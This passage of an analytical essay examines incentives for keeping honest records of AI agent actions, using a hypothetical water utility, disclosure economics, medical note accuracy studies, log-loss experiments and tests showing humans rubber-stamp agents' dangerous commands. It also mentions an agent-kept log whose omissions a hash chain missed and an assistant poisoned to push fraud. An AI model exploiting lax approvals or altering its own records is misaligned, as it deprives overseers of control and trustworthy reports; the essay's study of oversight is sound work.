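By then the utility has paid for the log. Keeping the entry costs $10 million. Deleting it leaves a gap, which has an expected cost of only $1.1 million if gaps lead to the loss 11% of the time. To deter deletion, the expected penalty has to reach $10 million. If investigators discover one deletion in four, the penalty for each discovered deletion would have to be $40 million. A rule just strict enough to make the utility start a log is therefore far too weak to stop it from deleting a bad entry. This is a practical reason for Rule 37(e) to reserve its harshest measures for intentional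 loss.

The manager could also replace the damaging entry with a false one. The table assumes that investigators catch one false entry in twenty and that each one they catch costs the utility $20 million.

| The utility's policy | Expected cost if a gap leads to the loss 11% of the time | Expected cost if it does so 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no log | $1.1 million | $5 million |
| Keep an honest log | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
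| Keep a log and delete damaging entries | $0.21 million | $0.6 million |
| Keep a log and falsify damaging entries | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |

A stricter rule on gaps gives the utility a good reason to start a log, but honest recording still isn't the cheapest policy. The rule makes deletion less attractive but not falsification, so it could leave investigators with a complete log that they can't trust. Deterring false entries through fines alone would take a $200 million fine for each one caught.

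These figures are based on treating the utility as one calculating person. But an operator who forgot to check the sensor is more likely to worry about being sacked than about the company's $10 million, and can falsify the entry with one click. Many people also won't lie in a record, whatever the numbers are. The 10% isn't fixed either, because operators who know someone will read the log may check the sensor more often.

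### When silence gives a company away

A company that has records can choose to withhold them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this might not work.

Suppose five utilities have each measured how often their operators properly review an agent's dosing changes. The rates are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. An insurer offers better terms for higher rates. Each utility can prove its rate to the insurer or stay silent, but it can't lie.

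If all five stay silent, the insurer assumes the average, 60%. The utilities at 100% and 80% would do better by proving their rates, so they do. The insurer now assumes that a silent utility is at 40%, the average of the remaining three. That gives the utility at 60% a reason to disclose, which lowers the average of the last two to 30%, so the utility at 40% discloses as well. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only the utility at 20% has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the insurer can infer its rate from its silence.

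The argument supports inferring that the withheld content is unfavourable, but only if the insurer knows that every utility has measured its rate. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not affect the firm's future earnings if released. One of Dye's explanations was that investors can't be sure the manager has any information to release.

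This changes the result for the utilities. If five of ten utilities have measured their rates, one at each level, and the other five have never measured theirs, the insurer's best estimate for the unmeasured five is the average, 60%. The utilities at 40% and 20% can now stay silent and be grouped with those five. The average for the seven silent utilities is about 51%, so the utility at 60% still discloses, but the one at 20% gets terms meant for a much more careful operator. If only one utility in ten had no measurement, a utility at 40% would disclose too, and the insurer's estimate for a silent utility would fall to about 34%.

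Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe firms with bad news as riding "on the coattails" of firms that know nothing. The firms that know nothing would like to prove it, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify their ignorance. This assumption may be less true of AI logs. The configuration history might show that a utility never switched logging on, and an investigator could then stop suspecting the utility of hiding a log. But where many companies use zero data retention or short deletion schedules, a company with something to hide is hard to distinguish from the others.

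A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes research on this problem, with the example of a firm that can't tell whether investors would prefer steadier or more variable cash flows. A log showing that operators answer approval requests in four seconds might please a customer who wants quick service and alarm a regulator. When a company is silent for this reason, its silence is weaker evidence that the record was bad.

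### Whether people distrust silence enough

Unravelling also depends on a suspicious audience. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, a sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or send nothing, but could not lie. A receiver guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Players were matched at random over 45 rounds.

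If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, a receiver who got no number would guess 1, and only senders with a 1 would stay silent. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but withheld low ones. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

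Senders can benefit from silence even when receivers make only a small mistake. If senders always hide 1s and 2s, the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guess 2 instead, a sender with a 1 gains a full point by staying silent, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing by doing the same.

Shoppers seem to have made the same mistake with salad dressing. Mathios (2000) compared sales before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Manufacturers had voluntarily labelled low-fat dressings but left many fattier ones unlabelled. The fattiest dressings lost market share once their fat content had to be shown. If shoppers had already treated a missing label as a sign of fat, the new labels should have made little difference.

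Jurors may be in a worse position than the laboratory players, since they usually decide one case and never learn what the missing record contained. But they hear from a lawyer whose job is to make them suspicious, which the players did not. The experiment gives courts a reason to tell jurors that a gap can matter, but it can't show how much weight jurors give to one.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

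A company that never runs a test has no result to disclose or delete. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by not learning anything it would have to disclose.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached what they call a paradoxical result, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When testing costs nothing and disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and got a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If the law instead requires sellers to disclose any result they have, buyers can take silence to mean that there was no test. The seller can then avoid testing without leading buyers to infer a bad result.

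Polinsky and Shavell added a cost of testing, which varies between firms. In an invented example similar to their model, the developer of the dosing agent can spend $2 million to find out how risky the agent is. Good and bad results are equally likely. The developer would earn $12 million after publishing a good result and $2 million after publishing a bad one. If buyers knew it had not tested the agent, it would earn $6 million.

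If the law requires publication, a developer that tests earns $7 million on average, or $5 million after the cost of the test, and would do better by not testing. If publication is voluntary, the developer can hide a bad result. Buyers become warier of silence, so suppose that a silent developer now earns $5 million. Testing then brings in $8.5 million on average, or $6.5 million after the cost, so the developer tests. Half the time, buyers learn that the agent is safe, which they would never have learned under the stricter law, but the other half they unknowingly buy a risky agent.

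Polinsky and Shavell found that either law can be better for society, depending on the size of these effects. The same is true in their model if firms are liable only for negligence. If firms have to pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, the two laws are equivalent, because buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk.

The model leaves out an important reason to test, because its firms choose how careful to be before they learn the risk and so can't use a bad result to repair the product. An AI developer usually can repair its product after a bad result. This gives the developer more reason to test, but it also increases the harm to everyone else if fear of a lawsuit stops the testing.

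Other work weakens the general case against mandatory disclosure. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) finds that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. An oil company, for instance, might not pay for a geological survey if it had to share the result with the landowner before buying the land. A developer selling an AI agent is in the seller's position. Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later qualified Shavell's result. When owners already know more than buyers before investigating, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better.

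All of these models are about sales. After an accident, the residents can't respond to the utility's silence by buying water elsewhere, but a court can order the utility to hand over what it has. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state can discover what a firm knows by using powers that private parties lack, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath. The models are most relevant to what a company does before an accident, when it decides which tests to run.

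### Investigations that do not assign blame

Aviation addresses the fear of blame by separating safety investigations from lawsuits. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international standards for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Investigators' records, including witness statements and cockpit voice recordings, generally stay out of other proceedings unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to future investigations.

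US law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. People can still sue, and lawyers can use the factual reports of the Board's individual investigators. Aviation protects people who explain what happened, but it gives companies little choice about recording it, because regulations require flight recorders on airliners.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System applies a similar idea to mistakes that didn't end in an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA does not use them for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

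A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most incidents they reported. Nørbjerg (2003), of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote that controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. But the law also made it an offence not to report, and controllers began to report many minor events that nobody had previously collected. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are easier to compare, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. It isn't possible to say how much of that increase came from the immunity and how much from the duty to report.

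The evidence from medicine is weaker. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to specialist patient safety organisations and generally keeps that material out of court. The Act doesn't protect patients' charts, and the Florida Supreme Court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) that it also doesn't protect incident reports that state law requires hospitals to keep. The US health department's inspector general reported that by 2019, 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But they could value the advice even if their staff didn't report more errors.

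Hospital staff may fail to report harm mainly because they don't see it as something to report, rather than because they are afraid. In an earlier study, published in 2012, the inspector general found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported in these cases. The patients had left hospital in October 2008, just before the Act's detailed rules took effect, so the study can't show whether the Act helped. But it suggests that legal protection will achieve little if nobody tells staff what to report.

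Under a law like Annex 13, a safety investigator could tell the water utility's night operator that an honest account of what happened at 2.14 would normally stay out of the residents' lawsuit. The investigator would probably learn more, and other utilities could fix the same fault. The residents could still use the pump logs, but they might lose the best explanation of them. Any such protection has to leave injured people with enough other evidence to bring a claim, which is easier to arrange for aeroplanes with compulsory recorders than for AI agents without them.

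### Records of AI use in 2025 and 2026

Axon, a police equipment maker, is a clear example of an AI company choosing not to keep a record. Its tool Draft One uses audio from an officer's body camera to write the first draft of a police report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of the tool in July 2025. When asked whether anyone could later see which parts the AI had written, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI replied that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". The manager said the company didn't want to create more "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

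The missing draft could matter in a trial. If an officer's testimony contradicts the report, the officer can blame the AI for the wording, and EFF notes that this would be hard to disprove. Axon points to its audit log as a safeguard, but EFF obtained examples and found that they revealed little about how officers used the tool. The manager's remark is good evidence that the prospect of disclosure affected the design, but weaker evidence that penalties did, because a disclosure headache can just mean that a busy office has more documents to hand over.

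A cautious company might also keep fewer of its own prompts if it fears having to produce them in court. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’*, warn other litigators about a court order that required a party to produce all the prompts and outputs from an AI-driven investigation it planned to use as evidence. The order included unsuccessful attempts, because showing only the successes would distort cross-examination. Keeping fewer prompts would be risky in that situation, because the investigation took place after the lawsuit had begun, when a duty to preserve evidence normally applies.

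In the US government, what counts as a record depends partly on what an agency chooses to capture. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains when agencies must preserve material from AI tools. Information is a federal record only if an agency has made or received it and has preserved it or ought to. According to the National Archives, output that stays on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily "received", but it may become so if someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes.

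According to the same guidance, some AI products let users switch an audit trail on or off. If an employee switches it on only as a personal reminder, and nobody circulates it or uses it in a decision, the trail is probably a personal file. An agency might instead log everything its employees do on their work devices. Graham reports that keeping such a trail in the AI system doesn't make it a federal record, but capturing it for an investigation would. An employee's queries could therefore disappear lawfully before anyone knows that investigators will need them.

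This could affect many people. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million users across government in May under AI deals negotiated for federal agencies. But agencies must still keep some records under the guidance. Their duty to document decisions includes substantive decisions reached orally, and material is more likely to be a record if an agency relied on it in making a decision. An agency may decide, for example, that staff who use AI to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act must save their prompts, in case they later have to explain the search to a court.

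Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use.

None of this shows that federal employees avoid recording their AI use because they fear punishment. But the loss of oversight that worries Ramzanali and Mullins doesn't depend on the motive. Some organisations keep fewer records for other reasons. In its guidance, the State of Oregon tells users to turn off saved history in generative AI tools, except in one protected version of Microsoft Copilot. Its stated reasons are to protect privacy and keep the state's data out of model training. An investigator who found no chat history at an Oregon agency would have no reason to suspect anyone of hiding something.

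### Making honest records the cheaper choice

People who favour penalties can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. The calculation for the water utility came out against honest recording because honest records were expensive, dishonest ones were cheap, and keeping no log was allowed, all of which legislators and regulators can change.

They can start by making the record compulsory. Even if a court drew no conclusion from a gap, the utility would keep an honest log rather than none once the expected fine for having no log exceeded $1.1 million. A regulator can also inspect the log before anyone falls ill, while a court learns of a gap only after an accident. California took this approach with AI-written police reports. Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, which rules out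 the design Axon's manager described.

Regulators can also make honest recording less costly. Suppose a utility that keeps an honest record and produces it promptly loses $6 million instead of $10 million. The expected cost of recording falls from $1.1 million to $0.7 million, so recording costs less than leaving a gap if a gap leads to the full loss more than 7% of the time. If investigators discover one deletion in four, the penalty needed to deter deletion also falls, from $40 million to $24 million. The discount should come out of fines rather than compensation, so that it doesn't reduce what residents receive.

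There is some evidence that credit for self-reporting works, at least alongside enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, or if they had recently been the target of enforcement. A company seems to need both a reason to expect discovery and a reward for reporting first. The Justice Department's new guidance on AI records offers similar credit to companies under investigation.

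The remedy for false entries is better detection more than larger fines. If investigators caught half of the false entries instead of one in twenty, the $20 million penalty in the example would be just enough to deter the water utility from falsifying records, and it would not need to rise to $200 million. Software can help by making any change to an old entry detectable and by sending a copy of each new entry to another organisation as soon as an operator clicks "approve", but it can't easily detect whether the operator looked at the sensor first.

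Testing is harder to require than logging. Polinsky and Shavell accept that forced disclosure would do no harm if the government could perfectly regulate which tests firms run, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Their example is US bicycle rules, which required manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables would last. A rule for dosing agents could easily have the same problem. It might require a test with a broken chlorine sensor but not with one that slowly drifts, and a developer worried about liability would have little reason to run the second test voluntarily.

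## How often unrecorded steps were in fact taken

The maxim "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done" would be accurate if people documented nearly everything they did. Since the 1970s, medical researchers have tested this by watching or recording clinicians at work and comparing their actions with their notes. Clinicians leave out a great deal, and how much depends heavily on the kind of step and who is writing.

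### Doctors' notes compared with recordings

*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 11 studies that compared direct observation with indirect evidence such as medical notes. One of the studies, from 1994, compared audio recordings of 516 consultations by 16 general practitioners in Nottinghamshire, England, with the doctors' notes.

The review reports the sensitivity and specificity of the notes for each step. Sensitivity, which is the same as the capture rate, is the share of steps taken that appear in the notes. Specificity is the share of steps not taken for which the notes are blank. The likelihood ratio of a blank is the specificity divided by one minus the sensitivity.

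| Step | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a blank | Chance the doctor skipped the step, with a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking advice | 31% | 99% | About 1.4 | 26% |
| Alcohol counselling | 29% | 100% | About 1.4 | 26% |
| Measuring blood pressure | 83% | 93% | About 5.5 | 58% |

The last two columns apply the likelihood ratio formula and the water utility's 20% prior to figures from Hrisos and colleagues, who did not calculate these columns themselves. With that prior, a doctor whose notes don't mention smoking probably discussed it anyway. A missing blood pressure reading is better evidence of a skipped step, but there is still a 42% chance that the doctor took the reading.

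A 20% prior probability that the doctor gave no advice is too low for smoking in an ordinary consultation, because most patients come about something else. If doctors don't mention smoking in 80% of consultations, a blank in the notes raises the probability that they didn't mention it only to about 85%. Someone who applied the maxim would usually be right, but would be right almost as often without reading the notes. This is probably why Hrisos and colleagues found that blanks about advice were usually correct, even though doctors recorded less than a third of the advice they gave.

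In another study in the review, observers watched family doctors in Ohio during more than 4,400 visits. The doctors' notes recorded 92% of the laboratory tests that observers saw but only 8% of the advice about diet. False entries were rare for both, so a blank is evidence that the step was not taken, with a likelihood ratio of about 12.5 for a test and 1.1 for advice. A laboratory test produces paperwork even if the doctor doesn't note it, while advice usually leaves a trace only if the doctor writes it down.

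For some steps, the maxim would have been wrong more often than right. In a 1975 study of 51 consultations by three paediatricians, some notes didn't mention a drug's dosage or how the drug worked. In most of those cases, the recording showed that the doctor had explained the missing information.

Recordings miss things too. Only one report in the review tested how well its direct method worked, and it found that video captured a median of 48% of a consultation's content. An audio recording can easily miss a doctor silently measuring blood pressure, which would make a true entry look false.

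### Differences between steps and between writers

Courts usually care about important steps, which clinicians record somewhat more reliably than minor ones. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside visits during surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. An experienced clinician graded each point discussed, calling it "major" if leaving it out of the notes would probably harm the patient's progress or delay discharge. The junior doctors taking notes recorded 67.6% of the 1,230 major points correctly and 4.1% incorrectly. They left out the other 28.3%, compared with 40.6% of minor points.

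If false entries are rare, a blank in the notes is about 3.5 times as likely when a major point was not discussed as when it was. For a minor point, the ratio is 2.5. This gives some support to the German rule, which applies its presumption only to essential measures. But if the prior probability that the team did not discuss a major point is 20%, there is still a 53% chance that they discussed one missing from the notes.

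Individual doctors differed more. One junior doctor recorded 88.9% of major points correctly and another only 35.5%, and more experience made no measurable difference. If misrecorded points count as missing, a blank has a likelihood ratio of about 9 in the first doctor's notes and 1.6 in the second's. Half of these doctors took notes for seven visits or fewer, so chance may explain part of the range. An investigator would probably still learn more from the same person's other notes than from a hospital average.

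Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, found that whether an issue is recorded also depends on who raises it. They compared video recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians at US Veterans Affairs clinics with the clinicians' notes. When the clinician had raised social or psychological issues, 92% of notes covered them, compared with 45% when the patient had. Only 31% of notes fully covered the medical issues that patients raised. These figures are shares of notes rather than of individual steps, so they don't show how often a step is recorded. They do suggest caution about concluding that no warning was given because none was recorded. If an operator told a manager that the chlorine sensor was unreliable, the manager's notes might not mention it.

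### Entries for steps nobody took

Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, had actors pose as patients and secretly record their visits to 36 doctors. In 105 notes, the doctors left out 455 findings and included 181 that the recordings did not support. Omissions were about two and a half times as common as unsupported findings, but the average note still had nearly two unsupported findings.

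In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) found false entries to be even more common in emergency departments. They followed nine trainee doctors through 180 patient visits at two hospitals. Recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the doctors documented as reviewed. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems documented as examined, counting only entries they could check.

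The first figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. They treated a doctor's statement that all other symptoms were negative as a claim to have reviewed all 14 groups. If they ignored that statement, recordings confirmed 54.2%. The sample was also small, and all the doctors came from one training programme. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed subtle examinations or brief visits to a patient. Twelve doctors took part believing the study was about how they carried out examinations, and three withdrew after learning its real purpose.

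False entries were most common for examinations least relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital problems, observers did not see 82% of the documented ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 5% of the documented examinations of the affected region. Berdahl and colleagues point to software that fills in standard text automatically and to US payment rules that reward longer notes.

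Checking doctors' notes and discussing the errors with them may help only a little. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent actors on 217 visits to 59 primary care providers in New Jersey. The providers documented tasks they had not performed in 18% of the checks. After the researchers showed them how their notes differed from the recordings and coached them, the figure was 16%. The share of tasks that providers performed but didn't record did not clearly change.

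When false entries are this common, both a blank and an existing entry are weaker evidence of whether a step was taken. None of these studies looked specifically at cases that ended in a lawsuit, where clinicians may have been writing during an emergency or after they knew something had gone wrong.

### Logs that software writes

How well the medical findings apply to AI depends on how the record is made. If the water utility's operator clicks "approve", the software should log it automatically. If the operator approves by phone, somebody has to remember to make a note, as a doctor does after giving advice. The medical figures are a reasonable warning that phone approvals may go unrecorded, but a poor guide to automatic logs.

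In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an agent's action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. They do not measure it in systems that organisations use, but they note that current records often omit approvals and retries or describe them poorly.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) measured how many entries logs lost on a test system. Software replayed recorded agent sessions, with more than 300 actions in about two minutes, while a separate program counted every action. One log came from the software that sent the agent's commands and the other from the server that received them. In the main test, Theodoro shut down the programs that carried both logs to storage and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, the first log missed 19% of actions and the second 30%. In 58 runs without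 an interruption, neither log lost anything.

If the two logs had failed independently, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both. In fact, about 17% were missing from both, because the same outage affected the two logs. The system's final state, such as a changed customer record, revealed some of these actions, but 6.8% left no trace in any of the three sources.

For a two-minute period that included such an outage, a missing entry would have a likelihood ratio of about 5 in the first log and about 3 in the second. These figures come from one test system with deliberate outages, so they don't show how often logs fail at real companies.

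An action can also lack its own entry even when no data has been lost. In another experiment, Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could carry out many operations with one command, and the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The logs kept the text of each script but had no separate entry for each action inside it. If the dosing agent worked this way, an investigator searching for an entry about chlorine might find none, even though the log had kept a script containing the instruction to raise the dose.

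A log can be protected against tampering and still be incomplete. In a hash chain, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, which helps reveal later changes but can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

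Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not show whether anyone approved them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a log can show that an agent sent a message without showing whose request authorised the recipient. Such a log can still contain everything developers need to reproduce faults. If a log has no place to record approvals, its capture rate for approvals is zero, so the lack of a recorded approval doesn't indicate whether anyone gave one.

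### Approvals without a real review

Even when an entry exists, it may show only that somebody clicked a button. Zhao notes that neither a logged confirmation nor formal permission shows what the person understood. Recent tests suggest that people often approve actions they should have stopped.

The largest of these tests appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent for programming that can ask its user for permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these requests, but most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

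Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But the decline over a session is a concern for any operator who answers approval requests all night.

People did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the group that relied on ordinary human review approved 96 of 238 requests (40.3%) in which the agent was overstepping its task. They stopped about 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The experiments used different tasks and requests, so it would be unwise to treat either figure as a general rate of careless approval.

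Interviews and incident reports suggest why approvals become automatic. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing agents' logs and changes because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge what the command would do. These are reports of problems, so they can't show how often approvals are careless when nothing goes wrong.

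An entry showing that the operator approved the dose at 2.14 would be evidence of a click but little evidence that the operator checked the sensor. It might even be evidence that the operator did not check, because a careful operator would probably have refused such a high dose.

An agent's settings can be more informative than the approval log. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. In such a session, an action may have no approval entry because the agent never asked for approval. If the utility had switched off requests for its dosing agent, investigators could conclude that nobody approved the change through the software, without estimating how reliable the log was, but they would still have to ask whether anyone had approved it by phone.

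### How to measure unrecorded approvals

No published study appears to have measured how often people approve an agent's action without leaving a record, which is the figure that matters most in the water utility case. Researchers could adapt the medical studies to find out. They would recruit several organisations whose staff approve agents' actions, then record the control rooms, the operators' screens and their phone calls. For each required approval, they would compare the log with what the operator did.

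Schwartz and colleagues sorted tasks into four groups that would also work for oversight steps: performed and recorded, performed but unrecorded, neither performed nor recorded, and recorded but not performed. The first two groups give the capture rate, which is the share of performed steps that were recorded. The other two show how often the log contains an approval that nobody gave.

A useful study need not be large. If researchers observed 100 approvals and found 85 of them in the log, the 95% confidence interval for the capture rate would run from about 77% to 91%, which is above the 75% that the residents need with a 20% prior. To support a supplier's claim of 99.9%, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 approvals and find no missing entries.

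Researchers should report separate figures for night shifts, alarms and phone approvals, and use a copy of the system to test what happens during an outage. They should also look for the same entries six months later, because routine deletion may have removed some.

The researchers could test whether operators review requests by adding a few that a careful operator would refuse, with a safeguard to stop the commands from running. They could also record whether the operator opened the sensor display before clicking. Operators who know the purpose of the study may be unusually careful, but hiding it raises ethical problems, and some may withdraw afterwards, as three of the emergency doctors did. If the least careful operators withdraw, the log will look more reliable than it is.

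Where continuous recording isn't possible, researchers could use capture-recapture, the method Theodoro tested. It estimates how many events are missing from two incomplete records from the overlap between them. Suppose the utility's log shows 80 approvals and its phone and email records show 60, with 48 appearing in both. The log then contains 80% of the approvals in the other records. If it also contains 80% of all approvals, there were 100 in total, and eight are missing from both sources.

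In Theodoro's main test, the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable test runs, or 269 of 300 if runs with technical problems count as failures. But in one set of simulations, where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that also left no trace in the system's final state, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so its width gave no warning of the failure. The same problem could easily arise at the utility, because an operator who approves a change in a hurry by calling across the control room may leave no log entry or phone record.

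## Telling what did not happen from what was not recorded

A capture rate describes how a log performs over many approvals, but an investigator usually has to explain a single blank. The states that could lie behind it tend to leave different traces, so the investigator can often rule some of them out without estimating a probability. At the water utility, this means asking six questions about the missing entry at 2.14, roughly in this order:

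1. Did the policy, a permit or the law require a record of this approval?
2. Was the logging software running at the time?
3. Did it cover this kind of approval?
4. Does the series of entries have a hole in it?
5. Do independent traces of the approval exist elsewhere?
6. Who could have altered or withheld the record?

Checking for a policy exemption first, then a logger fault, then tampering saves work. If the policy exempts emergency corrections, no record is missing, and nobody needs to examine the log for tampering. If the logger was down, the blank is almost useless as evidence, and the investigator should go straight to other traces. Tampering comes last because an exemption or a fault may explain a blank that looks suspicious.

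### Saving evidence before it disappears

The investigator can't always collect evidence in that order, because some of it disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt the old computer forensics rule of collecting first whatever will vanish first. The working memory of an AI system's processors can change within a single request. The context window, the full text the model received for that request, usually disappears with it unless software saved a copy. Logs are easy to recover if they exist. The documents a model searches also survive, but people keep editing them. The model itself and its training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them, so the people first affected by an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it.

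Access also limits how confident an investigator can be. In an invented example from the same work, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, who can examine the model's training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm, which has only its logs, prompts and settings, has medium confidence in its finding about how the failure unfolded. A regulator who sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs can show that it behaved harmfully, but not why.

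The regulator in the example also learns that the developer has updated the model since the incident. Because models change like this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model version and settings that produced it. They offer their workflow as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations. Its main advice is still easy for the water utility to follow, which is to suspend automatic deletion on the first day, copy its logs and settings, and ask the developer to preserve its own logs and the version of the agent that was running that night.

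### Was the recorder running, and did it cover the event?

Software can record why a field is blank. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a list of codes for this. Several of them give explanations an investigator would otherwise have to work out.

| FHIR code | Meaning | What it could mean in an approval log |
|---|---|---|
| not-performed | Nobody carried out the procedure | Nobody reviewed the request |
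| not-applicable | No proper value exists for this field | The policy exempted this change |
| unsupported | The source system can't handle this item | The software has no field for phone approvals |
| error | A system or workflow error made the value unavailable | The logging service failed |
| masked | Security or privacy rules prevent its release | The developer holds the value but won't show it |

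If the utility's log creates an entry only when someone approves a request, an ignored request has no entry where the code "not-performed" could be recorded. Creating an entry for every request would avoid this problem, but a person or software would still have to choose the right code, and a hurried operator may pick "unknown" every time. A false code is also as easy to enter as a false approval.

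Regular "still running" signals, called heartbeats, help with the second question. If the logger sends one every minute and another computer received them throughout the night, the logger can't have been down for half an hour, although it could have failed for a few seconds between two signals. But a heartbeat may show only that the program was running, not that its entries reached storage. In Theodoro's main experiment, the programs that failed were the ones carrying the logs to storage. Heartbeats should therefore travel by the same route as the entries and end up in the same place.

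Planted test events check that whole route. The utility could protect the pumps, send a harmless test request through the approval software, have someone approve it, and then look for the log entry. If the log contained 392 of 400 test approvals over a year, the estimated capture rate would be 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96% to 99%. A blank would then have a likelihood ratio between about 25 and 100.

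The average could still mislead, because all eight missing tests might have come from one night's outage. The log would then have been almost perfect on other nights and useless on that one. Tests close in time to the incident are more informative. If the log contains tests from 2.10 and 2.20, any outage that removed an entry at 2.14 must have started and ended within those ten minutes. These tests cover only approvals that people click, so the utility would have to test phone approvals separately.

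Even a working logger may not record the kind of event in question. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the logging failures that matter under the EU AI Act into five types. A log may omit whole categories of event, lack fields such as the operator's identity, be kept for less than six months, be filled in by hand or hold only a sample of events, or fail to identify the version of the AI system that acted.

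Sampling is easy to overlook. If a log keeps a random one in ten approvals, a blank is only about 1.1 times as likely when no approval happened as when one did, even if the log works perfectly. Driouich and colleagues built a tool that uses companies' answers to compliance questionnaires to find these logging failures. An investigator could use it to decide where to look, but somebody still has to check the software because a company can describe its logging wrongly.

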